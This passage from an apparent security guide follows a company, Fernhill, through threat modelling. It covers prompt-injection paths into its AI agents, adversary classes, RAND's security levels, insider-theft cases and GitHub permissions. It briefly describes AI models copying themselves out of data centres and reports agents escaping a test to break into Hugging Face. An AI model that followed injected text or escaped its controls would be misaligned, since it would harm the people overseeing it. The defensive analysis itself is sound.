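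Fernhill adds the two kinds of arrow in different colours. An authority arrow goes from a principal to whatever it can act on, and is labelled with the account or credential the principal uses. A text arrow goes from the person who wrote the text to the model that reads it, even if the text passes through several databases on the way.

| From | To | Kind | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Triage agent | Text | Issues |
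| Triage agent | Application repository | Authority | The agent's own token |
| Customers | Assistant | Text | Emails, and delivery notes in order records |
| Assistant | Refund function | Authority | Fernhill's payment credential |
| Platform engineers | Infrastructure repository | Authority | Their own accounts |
| Contractors | Documentation repository | Authority | Their own accounts |
| Release workflow | Package registry | Authority | The publishing token |

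On a plain data-flow diagram, the triage agent looks harmless because issues go in and labels come out. The new arrows show that text written by a stranger reaches an agent that acts with Fernhill's authority. Wherever a text arrow ends at a model and an authority arrow leaves it, the team asks what the writer of the text could do with that authority. The diagram does not show how the model will respond to the text, so the team has to test that.

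Drawing each text arrow from whoever wrote the text also reveals less obvious cases. The assistant gets order records from Fernhill's own database, but customers type the delivery notes in those records. Yang and colleagues found that agents reviewing an instruction file loaded it as part of their own instructions, and in several cases obeyed it. Anyone who proposes a change to such a file is therefore also writing text that the reviewing agent may follow.

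A text arrow in the diagram gives its writer no authority. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) uses the example of a reimbursement, where an agent can pass on a message that somebody has approved a payment without having the right to approve or make it. If a customer writes that the shop's owner has agreed to a refund, the assistant has only the customer's claim and needs to confirm it through the owner's account.

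Brauchler's advice is stricter. He treats a language model as a possible attacker and would deny it access to anything an attacker should not have, especially if it reads untrusted text. Taken literally, this would rule out Fernhill's assistant, which can issue refunds, because customers should not be able to issue their own. Fernhill keeps the refund function and draws a trust boundary between it and the assistant, so the function checks the order and amount independently.

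The coding agent's authority arrow is harder to draw because nobody has decided which account the agent will use. If it uses the account of the engineer who starts it, it can reach everything that engineer can, and the logs will record its actions under the engineer's name. If it had its own account, Fernhill could give it less access and tell its actions apart from the engineer's. The identity manager has to settle this before the team can finish the diagram.

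## Choosing which adversaries to defend against

The arrows in Fernhill's diagram show what each principal can reach, but not who would want to attack the company or how hard they would try. Controls that stop a bored teenager may not delay a professional, so whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it.

### Writing an adversary down

A description of an adversary needs five entries: the access they start with, what they want, what they can spend, how long they will keep trying, and how much they mind getting caught. Each entry has to be specific enough for a tester to imitate, which "a sophisticated attacker" is not. Fernhill's team starts by describing two people.

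| Entry | Refund fraudster | Departing engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | An email address | Write access to the application repository |
| Goal | Refunds for goods they have kept | A copy of the weights for a competitor |
| Budget | $1,000 | Almost no money, but two years' knowledge of the systems |
| Patience | A week | The three months before leaving |
| Tolerance for getting caught | High, because the name is false | Low, because they want another job in the industry |

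Fernhill can give a tester $1,000 and a week to play the fraudster, and ask a trusted engineer to attempt the theft from an ordinary account. If the tester fails, Fernhill has learned that one person with $1,000 could not get a refund in a week, but very little about a gang with more money.

Teams tend to skip the last two entries, although they affect which defences work. Logs deter an engineer who has a career to lose, but do little to deter a fraudster using a false name. If Fernhill deletes its logs after 30 days and an adversary waits six weeks between breaking in and copying anything, the record of the break-in will be gone before the copying starts.

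Published descriptions of adversaries are often incomplete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which explains how the company manages catastrophic risks, refers to a "well-resourced team" that might misuse a model. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from leading institutions. This specifies the team's budget and skills, but a tester would still need to know how long the team will work and what risks it will take.

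### Six classes of adversary

| Class | Starting access | What makes the class different |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged outsider | Whatever the public has | Can write text that Fernhill's agents read |
| Holder of a stolen account | Everything the account's owner can reach | The logs show the owner's name |
| Supplier | Code or services that Fernhill already uses | Harmful changes look like ordinary updates |
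| Insider | Their own permissions | Knows which checks people skip |
| State service | Whatever it can buy, steal or compel | Can pay for years of work and use any of the other routes |
| AI agent acting beyond its authority | Its tools and credentials | Can do harm that nobody intended |

When a product contains an AI agent, outsiders need to be divided further. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha (2026) separates people who send an agent instructions from those who use indirect prompt injection, which means planting text for the agent to find. People in the second group may never use the product, so Fernhill may have no account to close. Dehghantanha also lists outside services that an attacker has taken over. For example, if an agent accepts instructions from a particular email account, whoever controls that account can instruct the agent.

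The five entries need some adjustment for an AI agent, which has no savings or career to lose. Fernhill records how many actions the agent can take, how long it can run, and whether anybody would notice a harmful action before the agent had finished. Under "goal", it lists the task an engineer gave the agent, plus anything that text from a stranger might add.

One person can also fall into several classes. An engineer who takes a bribe from a state service has an insider's access and a state's money. The team therefore records access and budget separately and does not assume that insiders work alone.

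### RAND's scale

AI companies and security researchers often describe adversaries using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research institute RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and looked for evidence of real attacks. They listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to stealing a model's weights, in nine categories:

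- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether, for example by finding a less secure copy
- methods specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired

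RAND also defined five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. For each class it described a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop operations of that size. The table condenses the class definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Its budgets are upper limits, and each security level includes everything in the levels below it.

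| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical operation | What the matching level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skill, several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist, or an untargeted attack | A second login step, access logs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | A hacker looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside reviews |
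| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider | $1 million | A criminal syndicate, a disgruntled employee | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by several people, an insider threat programme |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year | $10 million | A standard operation by a leading state-backed group | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights while in use |
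| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | A top priority of one of the most capable states | Weight storage cut off from outside networks, supervision of everyone with access |

To connect the classes to the levels, the experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with only the most common protections. RAND then put each defence into the lowest level whose matching class scored above 1 on the vector the defence guards against, and adjusted the result after further discussion. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a company could defend itself well against criminals without considering those eight.

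The scores refer to single operations, but an adversary can try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. RAND also warns against pricing a state's attacks one at a time, as one would in an attack tree. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state service that already has one can reuse it, so its next attack costs far less.

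RAND's scale first covers insiders at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. It groups them with criminal syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ. This grouping is the weakest part of the scale for a small company. Fernhill has little reason to expect ten professionals to spend months attacking it, but any of its employees could be an insider threat, so it should adopt the insider measures from SL3 even if it can't yet afford the rest.

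The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Above that, opinions ranged from thinking SL3 would stop everybody to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND considered only the theft of weights from frontier models, the most capable of their time. It left out poisoned training data and any prompt injection that does not make a system run code. It also assumed that the weights take up terabytes, which makes a theft slow and easier to notice. Fernhill's model is much smaller, so a limit on how fast data can leave would protect it less. For the publishing token, the five classes are still useful for describing who might attack, but the matching levels cannot be used to judge whether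 the defences are sufficient.

### Work on the highest level since 2024

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. She stressed that this was her own assessment, since companies do not publish the information. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force with Philip Reiner. It has more than 50 members from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and government, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

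Thiergart added two concerns to RAND's concern about the theft of model weights. An adversary might sabotage a model or its training data, perhaps so gradually that the developer notices only disappointing results. A capable model might also try to copy itself out of a data centre or take control of the centre's resources, so she wanted companies to treat their own AI systems as a new kind of insider.

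The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns SL5, the highest level, into a list of requirements. The June 2026 edition contains 43 controls and builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and starts with buildings, hardware and staffing, which companies have to plan years ahead.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about part of the problem. It proposes data centres that run finished models, with one-way data connections and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND believes companies could build them now with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because their software would be fixed and their connections limited. The design does not cover training. RAND's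 next step is a detailed design and a prototype, so nobody has yet shown that such a centre would withstand an attack by a state.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. They listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones include former employees and people who draw out secrets in casual conversation, because an engineer can easily remember a technique but cannot memorise a set of weights. The 20 experts they consulted judged that even amateurs could exploit stolen credentials, configuration mistakes and compromised software suppliers. These are opinions, not measured success rates, but they suggest that Fernhill would still face most of its ordinary problems if it excluded every well-funded adversary from its threat model.

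### Which insiders the companies cover

Anthropic's policy has changed most visibly in how it treats insiders. Its ASL-3 security standard has a similar name to RAND's SL3 but does not defend against the same adversaries.

| Version | Effective | Position on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Explicitly excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3 |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes all state-compromised insiders, and all "sophisticated" ones |
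| 3.4 | July 2026 | Recommends that the industry guard against insiders with the highest level of access; Anthropic itself plans to monitor insiders |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. The term covered anybody who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request it temporarily. The security standard excluded these insiders but still applied to other employees, criminal groups and corporate spies. The policy did not make clear whether an employee of a cloud company that hosts the weights was an insider or a potential corporate spy, and therefore whether that person was in scope.

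Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that once AI can automate or greatly speed up AI research, developers should be able to argue convincingly that the highest level of access, even the chief executive's, would not make it much easier for a malicious insider to cause a catastrophe. For its own part, Anthropic promises to log all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. This monitoring may catch an insider, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting the stronger standard unilaterally.

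*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, reports that OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" capability level or are likely to, even if OpenAI never releases them. This determines which models get more protection, but does not identify the adversaries they need protection from. The essay also criticises companies for rarely specifying what additional security their riskier models will receive.

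It also estimates that frontier companies are roughly at SL3, while their most dangerous internal models need protection from OC4 adversaries or stronger. As evidence, it cites an incident reported in April 2026, in which unauthorised people used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The essay acknowledges that Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure, which lets only approved programs run. Outsiders cannot check the estimate or the companies' progress very well.

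The 2025 change to Anthropic's policy could be criticised for narrowing the scope to fit Anthropic's existing defences, since the newly excluded people had the shortest route to the weights. The policy leaves out states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten comparably capable groups, because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. That reasoning is weaker for an insider, who could pass the weights to a terrorist group that the model would help.

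Better arguments for the exclusion are that it is very hard to defend against people who need access to do their jobs, and that a company already has commercial reasons to keep their number small and vet them carefully. The narrower scope also did not mean that Anthropic had no controls on insiders. Its published 2024 plans, which remain in the public version history (Anthropic, 2026), included temporary access, approval by other employees and an insider threat programme. Anthropic clearly promised less in 2025, but outsiders cannot tell whether it also reduced its protection.

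In 2026 Anthropic gave a different reason for moving its most ambitious standards into recommendations. It argued that total risk depends on all developers, and that if only the careful ones paused, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. The argument is reasonable for a pause, which competitors can exploit, but less convincing for insider controls, because a company can require two people to approve each use of the weights whatever its rivals do. But such controls slow research, and the SL4 and SL5 measures that RAND's experts disputed most were the ones that reduce productivity and collaboration.

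### Legal requirements

A company cannot rely on these policies to determine what the law requires. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and deals separately with statutes, such as California's SB 53, that define such terms by specific thresholds. METR, which evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but warns that this template may not fully comply with the code.

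Fernhill's lawyer therefore checks the rules themselves to see whether SB 53, the EU code, New York's law on frontier developers or the UK's code of practice on AI cyber security applies to a company that adapts somebody else's model. If one does, the team must include any adversary it names in the threat register, however unlikely an attack seems.

### Leaving an adversary out

Fernhill's team first asks whether an adversary would want the asset, then whether they could plausibly reach it, and then how much harm would follow. The team may leave an adversary out of the register if any of these answers is reassuring. The last question is whether Fernhill could stop them, and a "no" is never a reason to leave them out. An adversary who is plausible, dangerous and too strong for Fernhill stays in the register as a risk that a named person has accepted. Otherwise the register would omit the company's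 worst gaps.

For each asset, the team decides separately which adversaries to defend against. A state service could steal Fernhill's weights, but the model they came from is free to download, so the team left state services out of the threat model for the weights. The record of that omission follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adversary | A state service running an OC4 or OC5 operation |
| Asset | Model weights |
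| Why we left it out | The weights would give a state little that it cannot download |
| Remaining harm | The model might reproduce some customers' messages |
| Still in scope | Theft of the weights by criminals, suppliers, employees or an AI agent |
| Approved by | The head of security |
| Reopen when | Fernhill trains a model from scratch, or a government becomes a customer |

The publishing token is different, because it can be used to reach the shops' websites and a state might be interested in the people who visit them. Fernhill could not withstand 100 specialists working for a year, so the chief executive signs the entry as an accepted risk. The build engineer still has to close number 7 in the register, because closing it also stops weaker adversaries, such as someone using one engineer's stolen account.

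## Insiders: people who already have access

Fernhill's departing engineer wants to copy the weights for a competitor and can start looking for them without breaking in. An outsider must first get past a login or a locked door, and a team can write that step down, name the control that should stop it and test that control. An insider's attack path may have no such step, because the company has already provided the account, laptop and badge, and most of the actions on the path are part of the insider's job.

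A single log entry rarely reveals a malicious insider. Someone who opens a design document is usually doing their job. If the same person opens 40 documents unrelated to their project, sends files to a personal account and then resigns, the three facts together look like theft, but each may be known to a different person. Fernhill's team writes each insider path as a dated sequence of steps and notes which system records each step and who reads the record.

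Looking for suspicious patterns in staff behaviour produces false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, one of whom is stealing, and its software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest staff. It will flag about 100 honest people and probably the thief, so fewer than one alert in 100 is right, and somebody has to look into each one.

### Copying, sabotage and unapproved change

| Aim | Example at Fernhill | Permission used | What gives it away |
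|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A researcher takes a checkpoint to a new employer | Reading the weight store | Files leaving the company, then a resignation |
| Sabotage | A researcher spoils a colleague's training runs to get more computing time | Editing shared training code | One person's runs fail far more often than anybody else's |
| Unapproved change | An engineer finds the refund rules too strict and rewrites them | Updating the live assistant | The prompt in use differs from the one reviewers saw |

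The researcher who copies a checkpoint already reads the weight store every day to run evaluations. Fernhill also lets researchers keep a checkpoint on a work laptop while debugging, so copying one there breaks no rule. Only moving it from the laptop to a personal account crosses a trust boundary. If Fernhill does not record what leaves its laptops, its logs will not show the violation.

The researcher can sabotage a colleague's training jobs without taking anything out, by editing a shared file that those jobs load. The jobs then crash or the model learns badly. Both happen every week for innocent reasons, so the colleague first looks for their own mistake. This attack crosses a boundary between two people's work, which Fernhill's diagram leaves out because it shows the whole training run as one circle.

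The engineer who rewrites the refund rules in the prompt may believe the change helps customers. The engineer can make it in one step, using a permission meant for emergencies, and the new rules reach customers within minutes. This is the easiest of the three cases to detect, because a program can compare the prompt in use with the approved one without anyone having to judge the engineer's motives.

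### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The best-documented case of copying concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He worked on software that helped GPUs, the chips on which most companies train models, run efficiently in Google's data centres, and the job gave him authorised access to confidential designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. He changed the format of the documents first, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google did not know that a Chinese start-up had offered him a post as chief technology officer around June 2022, or that he had founded his own company in Shanghai by the end of May 2023.

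Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files. The US Department of Justice raised the figure to more than 1,000 in a new indictment in February 2025, and at trial it cited more than 2,000 pages.

According to prosecutors, Google already had many of the usual protections. It restricted the designs to staff who worked on them, required a second login step, logged certain transfers and compared the location of each login with the owner's badge scans. Prosecutors had a reason to describe these measures generously, because American law treats information as a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable steps to protect it. Most of the measures could not have stopped Ding, because he needed the designs for his work. The badge check works only if people use only their own badges, and the indictment says a colleague scanned Ding's while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at the office.

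On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files to another personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the files he had taken earlier. Google locked his laptop and searched his network history only after learning, three weeks later, that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google found the year of uploads in that history, but by then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

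The record of the first upload was 19 months old when Google found it. A search on 8 December would have taken little effort and would probably have found the rest. The signed statement did not stop Ding. The US Department of Justice said in its announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after signing it, less than two weeks before he resigned.

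A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out part of the conviction in August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was taking the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stood, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, and the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

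On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The theft is therefore proven unless he wins the appeal, but the link to the Chinese state is not proven. Such a short sentence may do little to deter a thief who weighs the risk of prison against a chief executive's post.

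### The recorder at OpenAI

Insiders can also record conversations. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, plugged into a USB port. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

Most public information about the discovery comes from the criminal complaint, as reported in AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, which had no camera when somebody installed the device. Cameras elsewhere in the building recorded him near it nearly a dozen times in September. He had also repeatedly used an internal tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars. None of those queries would look odd alone. After the discovery,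 OpenAI added a camera, which recorded him checking behind the television. Staff also opened a bag he had left unattended and found a similar recorder beside his wallet and identification.

These are allegations, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single count of secretly recording private conversations. The judge set the trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, but they have pointed to his contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for an AI project. Their October filing left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*).

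Prosecutors said in November that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer. Dozens were recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations in September, and many of these may have involved trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. A judge released him on a $1 million bond, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reverse the decision.

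OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement is about files and does not cover what the microphones picked up. If the prosecutors are right about the recordings, a good deal leaked without anyone touching the systems that security teams usually watch. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers are calling for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information. Limits on files would have done little here, but a door that opens only for certain badges might have helped. Fernhill's asset list had no row for conversations, so the team adds one for the meetings in which it discusses prices and security gaps.

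### Sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. In October it said publicly that he had maliciously interfered with a research team's training runs. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed the damage involved more than 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and other large models were unaffected.

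According to an internal notice that Chinese media reported in November, he had altered code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, and he had since denied the sabotage and blamed other interns. ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

The allegation rests on ByteDance's own account. Its public statement did not explain how it identified the intern, so other companies cannot learn much about detection from it. The case is more informative about permissions because, according to the company, an intern could change code that other people's training runs depended on. The size of the loss is disputed, which is typical of sabotage because nobody can say exactly how well a spoiled run would have turned out.

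### Unapproved changes to Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has blamed employees for two changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. In February 2025 users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then the company's head of engineering, said that a recently hired employee had made the change without asking anybody, and xAI removed it.

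On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 am Pacific time, bypassing its review process. It did not name the person. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

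Nobody disputes that the prompt changed, since users saw the effects, but we have only xAI's account of who changed it in May and why. In both cases outsiders reported the problem first, so the company's own monitoring was either missing or too slow. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check them for odd instructions, but only if the published version is the one in use.

Review also has limits, because controls on unapproved changes don't catch a bad change that the company has approved. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed a software update and did not suggest that anyone had bypassed its rules.

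### What each control stops

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | One person both writing a prompt and putting it into use | Two people working together |
| Approval by a second person | One researcher exporting weights alone | An approver who agrees without looking |
| Access that expires | Copying after a project has ended | Copying during the project |
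| Logs the insider cannot edit | An insider deleting the evidence | Anything, if nobody reads the logs |
| Prompt departure procedures | Use of an account after the last day | Copies made before the resignation |

Separation of duties permanently divides a task between roles. At Fernhill, product engineers could write the system prompt, but only the release workflow could put it into use. This control is the most directly relevant to the Grok cases, as long as it has no emergency bypass. The equivalent control against sabotage is to give each researcher a separate copy of the training code, so that colleagues receive a change only if they choose to accept it.

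Two-person approval lets anyone in a role perform an action, provided a second person agrees each time. It suits rare and serious actions, such as moving weights out of their store. A rule that a colleague must approve any upload of design documents to an outside account would have required Ding to explain himself in May 2022. However, such a rule can only cover transfers that the company's software recognises, and changing a file's format is one way to avoid recognition.

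Expiring access limits how much any one person can reach at a given time. A Fernhill researcher who changed projects last year may still be able to read the old checkpoints because nobody removed the permission. If permissions lapse after 30 days unless the researcher renews them, forgotten ones end automatically. Expiry would have made little difference to Ding, since he needed the designs throughout.

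Logs make the other controls enforceable and let a company measure the damage afterwards, although they do not prevent anything themselves. Fernhill's six platform engineers administer its servers, so by default they could delete the logs of their own actions. Kohnfelder and Garg left this problem to the customer's policies in 1999, but a company can now send a copy of each log entry to a separate store whose settings no platform engineer can change. At Fernhill, the head of security holds the account for that store, and a platform engineer checks once a month that entries are still arriving, because a stopped log is easy to overlook.

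Departure procedures are usually the simplest to get right. When somebody resigns, the company closes their accounts on the last day, replaces any shared passwords and tokens they knew, and collects their devices. Ding's case suggests reviewing older activity too, because his main uploads ended nearly eight months before he resigned and a review of his last few weeks would have missed them. Fernhill decides to keep its logs for two years instead of 30 days and to review the past 12 months of transfers whenever someone with access to the weights gives notice. It reviews everyone in that position so that a review doesn't imply suspicion.

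None of these measures would have kept a recorder out of a conference room. They also don't deal very well with careless insiders, although approval by a second person can catch an honest mistake as well as a theft.

### The cost to research speed

Each approval takes up two people's time, so the total depends on how often a company requires one. Suppose Fernhill's 14 researchers each open the weight store three times a day, and every request takes an approver five minutes and keeps the researcher waiting for 20. These invented figures give 42 requests a day, 3.5 hours of approvers' time and an hour of waiting for each researcher. An approver who sees 42 similar requests a day will also stop reading them, so the control becomes weaker as the number of requests grows.

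If Fernhill asks for approval only when weights leave the store, perhaps five times a week, the approvers spend 25 minutes a week and each request is unusual enough to read. A researcher can still look at the weights without approval. That is reasonable as long as the store's settings prevent researchers from copying the weights without approval, for example by saving them to a laptop.

Access controls also cause problems that are harder to measure. Researchers who cannot see one another's code repeat work and miss errors that a colleague would have noticed. People tend to discover expired permissions at night, when a training run fails because it can no longer read its data. Companies that develop frontier models lose more from such delays than Fernhill does, which helps to explain why RAND's experts argued most over the measures that slow research. Researchers hardly notice logging, so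 for a company that can adopt only one control, I would start there if somebody will read the logs.

### Staff who raise safety concerns

An employee preparing to report a danger can look much like one preparing to steal. Both may read documents outside their project, contact people outside the company and disagree with its management. An insider-threat programme that treats unhappy staff as a risk will therefore flag some of the people most likely to speak up. Even if the company never punishes them, other employees may decide to keep quiet. This problem is worse at AI companies, where some employees' job is to look for dangers in the product and discuss them with outside evaluators.

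A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. In early October 2026 the company confirmed that it had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

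Korbak wrote that the company told him in person that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking anything, and the researchers wrote in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The researchers also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it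 has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. Its research leaders said, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that they had found a breach beyond what the letter described and that they forgive mistakes made in good faith. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private, and said contracts with outside safety assessors were nearly ready.

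The general reply to the objection is fair. A company cannot protect its secrets if each employee decides alone what outsiders may see, and a leaked document can do harm even if the leaker meant well. But OpenAI has not published the evidence for its claim in this case, and the researchers cannot disprove an accusation whose details they say they never received. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone may break a rule about information and still be dismissed mainly for being inconvenient. Which account is right may not matter much to the remaining staff, who have seen three people who worked on safety dismissed, at least two of them, by their own account, over contact with outside organisations.

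Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that the supposed leak was a planning document from which he had removed anything sensitive, and that OpenAI had held against him a memo to its board about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. If he was right, the company punished somebody for pointing out an insider and espionage risk. Such punishment discourages staff from reporting concerns, and insider-risk programmes need those reports because colleagues often notice odd behaviour before software does.

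The law protects insiders who report risks only in some cases. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who shares the same information with one depends on the company's own rules for protection.

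Those rules can also apply the insider controls to the investigators. Fernhill writes down which outside organisations its staff may talk to and what they may share. Its software monitors access to assets but not what people write about the company. Reading an employee's messages requires approval from both the head of security and an outside lawyer, and the request goes into a log that neither can edit. A manager whom the employee has criticised takes no part in the investigation. Before Fernhill dismisses anyone for mishandling information, it gives them the reasons in writing, with the documents and dates, and a chance to respond.

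## How repository access turns into wider privileges

Most of Fernhill's insider controls apply to people, such as who can export weights and whose account closes on their last day, but workflows hold permissions too. A product engineer at Fernhill who does not know the publishing token and has no account at the package registry can still edit the release workflow's file in the application repository, and any step she adds runs with that token. GitHub does not check whether the person who wrote a workflow could have obtained its secrets herself.

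Anyone who can change what a workflow does can use any access the workflow has. Security engineers call a program like this a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. An engineer who changes a workflow in this way needs no stolen password, and GitHub allows every action she takes.

Someone can change what a workflow does without editing the workflow file, by altering the scripts it runs, the packages it installs or the files it restores from earlier runs. *WFX Phantom*, an analysis by the security company StepSecurity of attacks in November 2026, describes harmful code inside ordinary shell scripts that workflows were already running, where a reviewer who checked only the workflow files would have missed it.

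### Permission levels on GitHub

GitHub's documentation lists five roles for a repository that belongs to an organisation. Each role includes the permissions of the less privileged roles.

| Role | Intended for | What it allows in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Read | People who view or discuss the project | Copying the code and its history, opening issues, proposing changes from a copy of their own |
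| Triage | People who manage issues and pull requests | Labelling, assigning and closing them, without changing code |
| Write | Regular contributors of code | Pushing to any unprotected branch, merging pull requests, starting workflows, giving approvals that count towards a required review |
| Maintain | Project managers | Changing some settings, but not the sensitive or destructive ones |
| Admin | People who need full control | Deciding who has access, changing branch protection, deleting the repository |

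A repository that belongs to a personal account has only an owner and collaborators, and collaborators can write.

The biggest increase in privilege is from the triage role to the write role. GitHub's security guidance warns that anybody with write access can in effect read every secret configured for the repository. Fernhill gave its 30 product engineers write access so they could edit the application, which unintentionally gave them all access to the publishing token.

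### Workflows on unreviewed branches

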